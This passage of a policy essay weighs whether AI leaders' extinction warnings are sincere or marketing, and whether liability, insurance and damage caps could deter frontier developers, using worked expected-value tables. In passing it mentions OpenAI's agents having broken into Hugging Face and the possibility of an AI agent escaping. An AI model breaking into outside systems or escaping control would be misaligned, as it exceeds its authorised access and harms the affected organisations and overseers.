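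Leaders also judge small chances inconsistently. Musk thought a small chance of counterbalancing Google justified building AI. If so, a small chance that stopping a company would improve the outcome should also count in favor of stopping it.

How much difference stopping would make depends partly on the company's lead. If the most advanced company stopped when its nearest rival was four months behind, it could delay the frontier by about four months. The delay would be longer if the rival had been copying its work or racing mainly to keep up with it. A company in third place would delay nothing directly by stopping, though its departure might ease the pressure on the two ahead of it. The claim that stopping alone changes little is therefore least convincing when the leading company makes it.

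Foreign rivals are a harder problem for liability. In 2023 Hinton objected to a pause because "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here," Fortune reported. An American court can't easily collect damages from a Chinese developer that has no assets in the United States. This is like the two-company case in which only one company is liable. But racing has drawbacks even for the country that stays ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would leave less time for safety research and make cooperation with China harder. Officials who feared falling behind might also tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

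David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that AI leaders are wrong to think nobody can defuse the race. According to openparliament.ca, he said the leaders were frightened of what they were building and wanted someone to step in. He proposed controlling the supply of advanced chips, because developers need huge numbers of them, and the energy to run them, to keep up the current pace. Chip controls could restrain companies that American courts can't reach, but they would require governments to cooperate, which an ordinary lawsuit does not.

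If competition is what keeps a leader from slowing down, he should welcome a charge that falls equally on his rivals. In the two-company example, a charge of 3.3 on every racer would raise each company's net result from 2 to 4. According to Fortune (2026), Musk has suggested that the leading companies hold regular calls about safety, but calls would burden them much less than liability would. A leader who opposed the charge even if it bound every serious rival would need another reason, such as the benefits he expects from AI or a belief that the danger is small.

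## The view that the warnings serve the companies

A leader might also oppose the charge because he never believed his own warnings. Many critics of the industry think talk of extinction is good for business because it makes AI look powerful enough to justify enormous investment and keeps lawmakers busy with a danger that nobody can observe yet. If the critics are right, it is easy to see why the people who issue the warnings keep building AI.

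### How a warning can help a company

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies talk about harm that might come later as a tactic. Kayser-Bril, who is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that monitors automated decision-making, says this makes today's discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control the later harm. The tactic differs from that of the American cigarette companies whose heads met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Scientific findings about smoking had made them fear new laws, and they decided to call for more research rather than fight the findings directly. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always played down its own catastrophic risks.

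Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the timing. Neither the US government's 2016 list of AI risks nor the European Commission's 2021 list mentioned the collapse of society. The industry's extinction statement appeared in May 2023. By September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating its words, and seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology. Kayser-Bril doubts the chief executives planned this in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

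But ChatGPT also came out between 2021 and 2023, and would have changed any official's list of risks. The final AI Act gave the developers of the most capable models duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. So worry about future harm led to some regulation of these companies, even if it helped them avoid more.

The warnings may also work as advertising. A company that hopes to become one of the most valuable in history has to sell something extraordinarily powerful, and a machine that could end the species sounds that powerful. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes this argument and calls the warnings from Coxon and Amodei part of the pitch, "intentional or not." Richard Seymour's essay for Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism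 that feeds on hype and adds to it. The marketing theory can hold even if the warnings are sincere, and Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

Research going back to the 1940s has found that admitting an argument's weaknesses can make it more convincing, especially to educated or skeptical listeners, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. The column also describes how OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous for general release, then released it later. The main result was more curiosity about the company.

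In April 2026 Anthropic let only a few vetted companies use its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, as Neowin reported in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, though his own company had done much the same with GPT-2. But Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, which even the Straits Times columnist called unsettling, so Anthropic's warning may have been accurate even if it also attracted customers.

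Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, called the September 2026 push to slow down "self-serving" because it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese and open-source developers who are catching up. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* pairs his argument with Altman's announcement that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because its safety work made this an "ill-advised moment." Burry thinks the delay also helps the company by strengthening the impression that its technology needs extraordinary precautions. If both selling shares and declining to sell them count as evidence for his theory, we can't learn much from either about whether it is true.

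The companies' paid advertising is a better test. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. Some recent ones offered to organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. These commercials present AI to consumers as helpful and harmless. The frightening warnings may be meant for other audiences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* explains similar warnings about lost jobs as a pitch to investors, governments and businesses that buy software. But job losses are easier to sell to a business, because they suggest lower wages, than the risk that an AI agent bought to run the payroll might escape.

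### Why neither the words nor the building settles it

A statement is *cheap talk* if it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not he believes it. How much we learn from a warning depends on how much likelier a believer is to give it than a nonbeliever. Suppose we start out thinking that a chief executive is equally likely to believe in the danger or not. If 90 percent of believers would warn the public, and 80 percent of nonbelievers would too because it attracts investors, hearing him do so raises the chance that he believes it only from 50 to 53 percent:

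0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

If warnings were bad for business and only 20 percent of nonbelievers would give them, the chance would rise to 82 percent.

Acting on a belief usually takes more commitment than stating it, so skeptics look at what the leaders do. Kayser-Bril notes that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 all ignored it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who helps lead President Trump's council on science and technology, told CBS News in September 2026 that running a frontier developer makes no sense for someone who thinks frontier AI will end humanity. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. He wanted Amodei either to explain how Anthropic would make its systems safe or to let someone else run the company.

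The same arithmetic applies to this argument. If all nonbelievers would keep building, and 60 percent of believers would too because they expect a rival to take their place, then seeing a leader continue lowers the chance that he believes in the danger from 50 to 37.5 percent. That is some evidence that he doesn't believe in it, but it would be much stronger if believers rarely continued. Sacks gave a reason they might continue when he said in the same interview that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused.

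We also can't infer from the conduct of current chief executives what most people who believe in the danger would do. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Coxon left Anthropic. A chief executive who resigned for the same reason would no longer be in the group we are judging, so those who remain either don't believe in the danger or believe in it and carry on.

### Different words for different audiences

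A person who holds a belief should express roughly the same view everywhere, but OpenAI's lawyers did not express Altman's view in court. Musk was suing the company for abandoning its charitable purpose, seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). He wanted Stuart Russell to testify about AI safety. OpenAI asked the court to exclude Russell, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian," "speculative" and "alarmist."

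Altman and Russell both signed the 2023 extinction statement, which Meyer (2023) covered in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the Midas Project, a civil society group, accused OpenAI of a double standard. The group also noted that OpenAI's lawyers called worries about a careless race irrelevant to the case, though the company's charter expresses that worry. The article adds that OpenAI had earlier subpoenaed the group.

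The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected most of OpenAI's request. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Russell to say that AI is a transformative technology with substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. It excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, partly because he relied on other people's odds of extinction without adopting them as his own.

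Musk and OpenAI each treated the danger of AI as real or exaggerated according to what would help them win in court. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer raised the danger again at the trial in April 2026, telling the judge, "We all could die because of AI." She found it ironic that Musk had a company in the same business, and said this was not a trial about AI safety, though a federal court might hold one someday. Axios reported that OpenAI also questioned Musk's sincerity, arguing that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI while he thought he could control it.

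This is weak evidence about what Altman believes. A lawyer's job is to keep damaging testimony away from the jury, and Altman could fear extinction and still think that the odds Russell took from others did not belong in a dispute about a charity. But the lawyers did not have to call Russell a doomer. OpenAI evidently thought that ridiculing the danger would help it in court, and was willing to do so with a very large sum at stake.

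Altman's statements have changed too. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June he said, at least half in jest, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In early 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us." By November he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. In an essay published in September 2024, he didn't mention extinction, and the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the job market. His "very low" in July 2026 fits the trend.

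Altman may have changed his mind because ChatGPT mostly did what people asked, or he may have been listening to investors and lawyers. Either explanation fits poorly with the marketing theory. If talk of extinction attracted money, he had the most reason to use it while raising tens of billions of dollars, but that is when he toned it down. He sounded more worried again in September 2026, when he backed Amodei's call to slow down. The timing is consistent with both real concern and marketing, because OpenAI's agents had by then broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic was about to sell shares.

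Amodei also adjusts his language. He told Congress that AI models are like cars or airplanes, useful machines that "can be lethal if designed badly or misused." *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* objects that this is a strange comparison from a man who puts the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Legislators may have found the comparison easier to understand, but it makes the danger sound like one that ordinary safety tests can handle.

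### Evidence that the fear is real

The heads of the largest technology companies mostly play down the danger of AI, though they would presumably talk of extinction too if it helped sell the technology. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called it overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, told the New Yorker that AI was no different from a microwave oven.

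According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He apparently expected such warnings to bring regulation rather than customers.

The skeptics' one good answer to this comparison is that Microsoft and Amazon already had customers and cash, whereas a startup with a single product has to convince investors that it will change the world. The same claim could therefore help Anthropic and hurt Microsoft.

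Statements people made before they had anything to sell are harder to attribute to commercial motives. In October 2013, Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the field, and others, in an exchange whose record runs to 62 pages. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei did not work in technology at the time and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organizations could cooperate on safety as their number grew.

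Amodei also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs could avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. If Hedley's recollection is right, Amodei was privately warning colleagues who didn't want to hear about the danger.

Altman's private statements from 2015 are weaker evidence of what he believes. He sent his email about a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, a rich man who already feared the technology and who later gave OpenAI at least $38 million, according to Fortune. Altman may have been sincere, but he was also making a pitch, and his views may have changed over ten years of running a company.

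People with no AI company to promote share the concern. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though this could have cost him $2 million. Coxon probably gave up millions. Their willingness to lose that much money is good evidence that the two men believe in the danger and that it is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show what the executives who stayed believe.

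In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that it was "demonstrably false" to call the warnings a corporate publicity stunt, because researchers had been raising the concern for decades. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. He also said that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and consider this the next step in evolution. Larry Page has reportedly dismissed attempts to prevent extinction as "speciesist." Someone with that view could fully believe the warnings and still not want to stop developing AI.

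The theory that companies want regulation to shut out competitors also has a problem. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a bill passed by California's legislature in 2024 that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. Their opposition would be odd if they wanted strict rules, and it fits better with the view that they praise regulation in general because praise commits them to little.

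Making the warnings has become riskier since then. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and struck the doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Police said he was carrying an anti-AI document. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, complained afterward that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible," Gizmodo reported. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* calls it strange that founders who spent years warning the public are surprised when people believe them.

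That surprise matters because harm that follows from a warning is evidence of sincerity only if the speaker expected it. Nobody who signed the 2023 statement knew they were risking a firebomb. By September 2026 the leaders knew how angry people were, and Amodei and Altman still called for a slower pace, so those statements deserve more weight than the earlier ones.

The people who dismiss the danger have interests too. Huang, who called the idea of AI causing extinction nonsense, sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. Nvidia had just announced it would buy Hugging Face, according to NOWnews' *為何「AI三巨頭」要喊放緩發展？*.

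### Believing in a danger without acting on it

Many people sincerely think that flying harms the climate and still take planes on vacation. An AI leader could likewise mean what he says about extinction and go on as before. He might do so because of motivated reasoning, overconfidence or vagueness, and legal damages would affect him differently in each case.

In motivated reasoning, a person reaches the conclusion that suits him because he examines the evidence against it more harshly. An AI leader might accept that the total risk is high but decide that his own company reduces it. As Seymour observes, the danger then becomes his justification for building AI. The argument could be correct, but a founder who would become a billionaire if it were should be suspicious of how convincing he finds it. Having to pay damages would give him a financial reason to want an accurate estimate of the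 harm his company might cause, but also a reason to persuade himself that no court would blame him.

An overconfident leader can overestimate his safety work without fooling himself about his motives. Trout notes that founders of technology startups are famously optimistic and tolerant of risk, and that venture capital encourages this. Investors who expect most of their startups to fail want each one to pursue a huge success. Experience corrects overconfidence about common problems, such as chatbot errors, but a founder can be badly wrong about the risk of a rare disaster for years without finding out.

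Good intentions don't solve this problem. Trout describes an idealistic founder who doesn't care about losing money, wrongly believes he has made a superhuman system safe, and releases it over the objections of the few outsiders who know about it. The chance that at least one founder makes this mistake rises with the number of such founders, a problem philosophers call the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10 percent chance of judging a dangerous system to be safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 41 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>).

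Overconfidence weakens the threat of damages without removing it. If a founder thinks a $50 billion accident is a tenth as likely as it is, raising the damages tenfold would in theory offset his mistake, but few companies could pay $500 billion. Overconfidence gives Trout another reason to want compulsory insurance, because overconfident people buy less insurance than they should.

A belief can also be too vague to affect any decision. "A 25 percent chance that things go really, really badly" doesn't specify what would happen, when, or which system would cause it, so it is little help to a chief executive deciding whether to train a larger model. One way to test such a belief is to ask what he would do differently if his estimate were 2 percent instead. If he would do nothing differently, the number is an expression of unease, and his failure to act on it doesn't mean he has chosen his company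 over his life. An insurance premium might influence him more than his own p(doom), because it is a definite sum that he has to budget for every year.

### What insincere warnings would mean for liability

If the leaders don't believe their warnings, they haven't knowingly accepted a large risk of death. The argument that damages can't deter them depends on their having accepted that risk, so it would fail. Their warnings would be a sales pitch, and would give no reason to think these executives are harder to deter than the head of a drug company.

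A leader who privately thinks catastrophe is impossible could still worry about accidents he considers possible, such as a cyberattack. If courts adopted Weil's punitive damages, he would also have to consider the jury's estimate of how close such an accident came to catastrophe, because that estimate would determine the award even if he thought it ridiculous.

Sacks, who doubts the leaders' motives, thinks liability already influences their behavior. In September 2026 he told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic," since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes the post. Sacks was guessing at their motives, and he prefers product liability to new regulation, so he has a reason to think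 it works. But his guess contradicts the idea that the prospect of paying damages doesn't affect them.

Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote that AI companies are responsible for their products and could face civil or even criminal cases if they release unsafe ones. Sacks said he agreed with her, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with Bloomberg.

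The warnings could still weaken liability if they frightened lawmakers into replacing it. Sacks accused the companies of wanting "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," in the fuller text that Townhall published in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Under such a law, a developer whose approved model caused a disaster might owe the victims nothing. The Chinese report, however, describes Amodei as asking for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss slowing down. That exemption would not protect any of them from a victim's lawsuit.

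AI companies pay attention to liability rules, whatever their leaders believe about extinction. In April 2026, Fortune described Illinois as the latest battleground between OpenAI and Anthropic, as the state considered who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI. The companies would have little reason to fight over such liability if they thought it could never affect them.

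## Comparing the sums: personal risk, payable damages and the gain from going first

A company can take liability seriously and still find the sums too small to change its plans. Some people think this must be true of AI companies. They reason that a leader who fears extinction already has far more to worry about than payable damages, the most that the company and its insurers could pay on a judgment. One can test this claim with simple arithmetic, though most of the inputs have to be invented.

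### How much of the danger depends on one decision

Suppose a chief executive deciding whether to train a larger model thinks the odds of extinction are 25 percent if he goes ahead and 24.9 percent if he doesn't. Going ahead adds 0.1 percentage point of risk, and he faces the other 24.9 percent either way.

If he values his own life at $10 million, his expected loss from the total danger is $2.5 million, but canceling the model would avoid only $10,000 of that. Comparing damages with the full $2.5 million therefore overstates how much fear for his own life restrains him by a factor of 250. Damages need no such correction, because a company that cancels a model avoids all the liability the model would have created.

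The 0.1-point figure is only an illustration. It would take 250 decisions of that size to add up to 25 percent, so the figure may be too high for a third-place company that is copying its rivals, though it may be too low for a company about to build something nobody else can.

### One decision in dollars

If the leader values his life at between $10 million and $1 billion, an added extinction risk of 0.1 percentage point is an expected loss to him of between $10,000 and $1 million.

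Suppose the same decision creates a separate 0.1 percent chance of a disaster that humanity survives, after which court judgments wipe out a company worth $1 trillion. The owners' expected loss from liability is $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion). An executive who owns 5 percent of the company bears $50 million of that, at least 50 times the cost of the danger to his own life.

Both sums are tiny compared with the loss to everyone else. At $10 million for each of 8.2 billion lives, an extra 0.1 percentage point of extinction risk costs the world an expected $82 trillion, or 82,000 times the company's expected liability. Weil told AXRP that he wants developers to be as cautious as if they owned the world and would lose all its value by destroying it. The threat of losing one company, even a very valuable one, is a much weaker incentive.

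The comparison between liability and personal fear is less certain, because $1 billion is probably too low a value for a very rich executive to put on his own life. An executive with $50 billion would presumably give up all of it to avoid certain death. If so, he should be willing to give up at least a thousandth of it, or $50 million, to avoid a one in a thousand chance of death. Avoiding that risk is then worth at least as much to him as avoiding his share of the liability, and liability would outweigh his fear only if the survivable disaster were more likely than extinction.

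A disaster that ruins a company may well be more likely than one that kills nearly everyone, since it need not kill nearly as many people. The table shows how the executive's two sums change with the assumptions.

**An executive's expected losses from one decision (illustrative)**

| Assumptions | Danger to his own life | His share of the liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of each event, life valued at $1 billion, 5% of a $1 trillion company | $1 million | $50 million |
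| Same, but he values his life at $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Same as the first row, but the added extinction risk is 1 point | $10 million | $50 million |
| Same, but the added extinction risk is 1 point and the survivable disaster has a 0.01% chance | $10 million | $5 million |
| Same as the first row, but victims win only one case in ten | $1 million | $5 million |
| Same as the first row, but he owns 1.3% of a $1.5 trillion company | $1 million | $20 million |

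These figures probably overstate what liability adds, because a disaster would cost the owners some of this money even if nobody sued.

The last row roughly describes Amodei. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Amodei kept about 237 million shares, including options and stock units, by the count in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price they were worth about $19.7 billion, or 1.3 percent of the company. (He holds 3.2 percent of the Class A stock, but the $1.5 trillion also includes other shares and employees' options.)

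Amodei's personal stake may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, though the company calls the pledge voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). If Amodei thinks of only the remaining fifth as his own, a 0.1 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of about $4 million. He also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, and victims who won a judgment against Anthropic normally couldn't collect from that money.

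### A little concern for strangers outweighs the damages

Even slight concern for other people changes the comparison. A leader who values a stranger's life at $125, one eighty-thousandth of its full value, would count an added extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points as a $1.025 billion loss across 8.2 billion people. That is slightly more than his whole company's expected liability. The loss would match his own $50 million share of that liability if he valued a stranger's life at only about $6.

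By this calculation, the leaders' concern exceeds payable damages, provided they have ordinary sympathy for others. But people rarely multiply their sympathy by 8.2 billion. Someone might pay $125 to save a stranger and still not feel a small risk of extinction as the loss of a billion dollars. The calculation gives the concern they would feel if they were consistent, which may be much greater than the concern that affects their decisions.

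If he is consistent and goes ahead anyway, he must expect a benefit worth at least $1.025 billion to him. He may think his company makes extinction less likely on balance. Or he may expect benefits for other people, such as cures and economic growth. Because he discounts strangers' gains as heavily as their losses, those benefits would have to be worth more than $82 trillion to the world before discounting.

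A leader's own profit could also outweigh his concern about extinction. Someone with Amodei's shares would gain $1.025 billion if the share price rose a little over 5 percent, and it rose 34 percent on the first day of trading. A leader who valued strangers' lives at $125 each could therefore care more about extinction than about damages, but more about his shares than about either.

How he would respond to liability depends on how much his expected gains exceed his concern, so neither figure alone is enough to predict it. If he puts the gains at $1.2 billion and the concern at $1.025 billion, he is $175 million ahead, and a $50 million share of the liability won't stop him. If he is only $40 million ahead, the same share will stop him.

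Liability is less likely to deter a leader who thinks his company lowers the risk. If he expects a new model to reduce the odds of extinction by 0.1 percentage point, the $1.025 billion counts in favor of building it. He would go ahead even if he felt the company's entire $1 billion of expected liability as his own loss. But liability would still give him a reason to take any precaution that made the survivable disaster less likely without stopping the project.

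### Which companies could pay $20 billion?

The company in the worked example had $1 trillion to lose, but most AI startups had far less in early 2025. Trout considered whether each developer could pay an unexpected $20 billion, about the most he thought commercial insurers would cover. He judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could and that several startups probably couldn't. He thought OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether its investors would provide more money or try to withdraw. The table compares his assessment with the position in late 2026.

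**Ability to pay an unexpected $20 billion**

| Company | Early 2025, according to Trout | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | Doubtful. Revenue of about $2 billion a year, valued at about $60 billion | Yes. Roughly $210 billion in cash, valued at $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | Unclear. An estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024, valued at $300 billion | Still private, with no prospectus to check |
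| xAI | More likely than other startups. Valued at $80 billion and backed by Musk | Probably, if victims can reach the assets of SpaceX |

Anthropic's financial position has changed the most. thezvi put its cash at $131 billion in October, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the share sale raised about $79.4 billion more. That makes about $210 billion before any later spending, enough to pay $20 billion ten times over. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* attributes most of that loss to a rise in the value of bonds that convert into shares, which doesn't use up cash.

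Musk's AI business now belongs to SpaceX, which raised a record $75 billion in June. Anthropic has since broken that record with $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both companies can evidently raise huge sums when investors are enthusiastic, but after a disaster investors might rush to sell, as Trout warned about OpenAI.

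A company that can pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic's $210 billion in cash would cover about a fifth of $1 trillion in damages, and other creditors would want some of it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with Musk's company by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If suppliers claimed all of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, and they and the victims split the cash in proportion to what they were owed, the victims would get about $117 billion, or 12% of their damages.

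That estimate is pessimistic because the suppliers could reduce their losses by selling their computing power to someone else. A bankruptcy court might also give the victims shares in the company, which could be valuable if customers still wanted its models.

The owners could lose everything even if the victims collected very little. A 0.1 percent chance of a judgment that took all of Anthropic's cash is worth $210 million to the victims. If the judgment also wiped out the shareholders, their expected loss would be $1.5 billion at the offering price. The $1.5 billion is the better measure of deterrence. Victims could expect compensation closer to $210 million.

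Insurance would add little to the damages an AI company could pay. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses, and that money also has to cover claims on the country's homes, cars and businesses. He expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which would leave some of the most likely AI catastrophes uncovered. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

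In early 2025, $20 billion of insurance might have determined whether people harmed by Anthropic got paid. By November 2026, the same coverage would have increased what the company could pay by less than a tenth. The best argument for requiring the richest developers to carry insurance is therefore that insurers would inspect them and charge them for risk in advance.

### What a $20 billion cap would do

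If a law capped damages at $20 billion, the expected liability in the worked example would fall from $1 billion to $20 million. The 5 percent owner's share would fall to $1 million, which is no more than the cost of the risk to his own life if he valued his life at $1 billion.

The cap would also weaken a company's financial incentive to spend on safety. In the safety-spending example based on Shavell's model, a company that could pay for all the harm would spend $6 billion on precautions. With a $20 billion cap, even the first $1 billion spent would save the company only $1 billion in expected damages, so it would have no financial reason to spend anything.

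Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends caps because companies can't pay more than they have. He proposes setting the cap well above what developers could pay and making them buy insurance. This works for a poor company. If a startup has $5 billion and the law makes it carry $20 billion of insurance, a $20 billion cap leaves its victims much better off than unlimited liability without insurance.

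But a cap fixed in dollars protects a larger share of a company's value as the company grows. A $20 billion cap would have protected two thirds of Anthropic's value from a judgment when the company was worth $60 billion, and it protects almost 99 percent at $1.5 trillion. That cap no longer meets Trout's condition for Anthropic, because it is far below what the company could pay.

Trout also thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less without making them more careful. He offers no measurements to support this, and nobody has any. In the safety-spending example, a company with $200 billion to lose would accept a 0.63 percent chance of an accident, four times the chance it would accept with $1 trillion to lose. The result could easily be different if safety spending stopped working sooner.

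The public may need developers to do less if the danger comes from building a system at all. Trout sees doing less as a drawback because AI could bring large benefits to people other than the developer. He also worries that insurance premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

In return for the cap, he would make developers strictly liable. He would also make the developer the only party liable, so that insurers could put their full capacity behind one policyholder. Victims could gain from this trade. Suppose they would win only one negligence case in ten. Without a cap, a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm would then create an expected liability of $100 million for a company able to pay in full. Strict liability would raise that to $200 million with a $200 billion cap, but lower it to $20 million with a $20 billion cap. Victims would gain under the lower cap only if they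 would otherwise win fewer than one negligence case in fifty.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

A company also has to compare its expected liability with what it would lose by waiting. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of that loss. Moran reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) that the company took in $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Subtracting the $16.3 billion from the first half leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter. thezvi gives $16.8 billion, which he says was up 45 percent from the previous quarter.

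If Anthropic had been three months behind that schedule, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $11.6 billion, or $5.2 billion less. thezvi cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent. That margin is less certain than the revenue, but if it is right, the delay would have cost about $570 million in profit. The $1 billion expected liability from the worked example would outweigh that.

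Investors care about much more than one quarter's profit, though. The $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of it depends on future growth. According to thezvi, Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI and others that quarter, and prediction markets lowered its expected value by about 4 percent when the results came out. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, a 4 percent drop is $60 billion, while a 0.1 percent chance of ruin is an expected loss of only $1.5 billion.

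The 4 percent is a crude estimate of what a lead is worth. It may be too low, since investors already knew that Anthropic was having a difficult quarter, or too high, because some customers disliked how the company retained data and business may have been seasonally slow. But even if a three-month lead added only 1 percent to the company's value, it would be worth $15 billion, ten times the expected liability.

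A company that could lose everything should give up a lead worth 4 percent of its value only if doing so cuts its chance of ruin by more than 4 percentage points. This threshold stays the same as the company gets richer, because the value of the lead and the possible loss grow together. But if damages were capped at $20 billion, even a disaster that was certain to happen would cost the company less in damages than the $60 billion lead was worth.

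Delaying by the same amount as every other developer would preserve Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, as in the two-company example, but would still postpone everyone's profits. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, receiving all of its future profits three months later would reduce Anthropic's value by about 2.4 percent, or $35 billion. A one-year delay would cost about 9 percent, or $136 billion.

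Moran reported that Amodei, in the essay he published that September, wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If a shared year of delay cut Anthropic's own chance of a ruinous but survivable disaster by more than 9 percentage points, its shareholders should want the delay for financial reasons alone. A cut of only 1 point would still be a large improvement for everyone else, but shareholders would need a reason other than money to want the delay.

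Weil told AXRP that he would want a developer to wait six months for better safety tools if releasing its system now carried a one in a million chance of extinction. At full value, that chance is an expected loss of $82 billion. For a company like Anthropic, the wait would cost about $70 billion at the same 10 percent return, so waiting would be worthwhile if the new tools removed nearly all the risk. But for the owners of a $1.5 trillion company, a one in a million chance of losing it is an expected loss of only $1.5 million, which would justify waiting for less than half an hour.

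Liability could do more to encourage precautions that don't require delay. At a 0.1 percent chance of ruin, Anthropic's owners should be willing to spend up to $1.5 billion on better security or containment if it removed that chance entirely. They could do this without giving up a lead worth $60 billion.

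## What made AI companies slow down in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all stopped or delayed some of their work. The leading companies are often only months apart, so a delay can let rivals get ahead. These decisions are therefore better evidence of what influences the companies than anything their executives have said about the odds of catastrophe. If a lead over rivals is worth tens of billions of dollars, damages that a company can afford to pay should rarely persuade it to wait.

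### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

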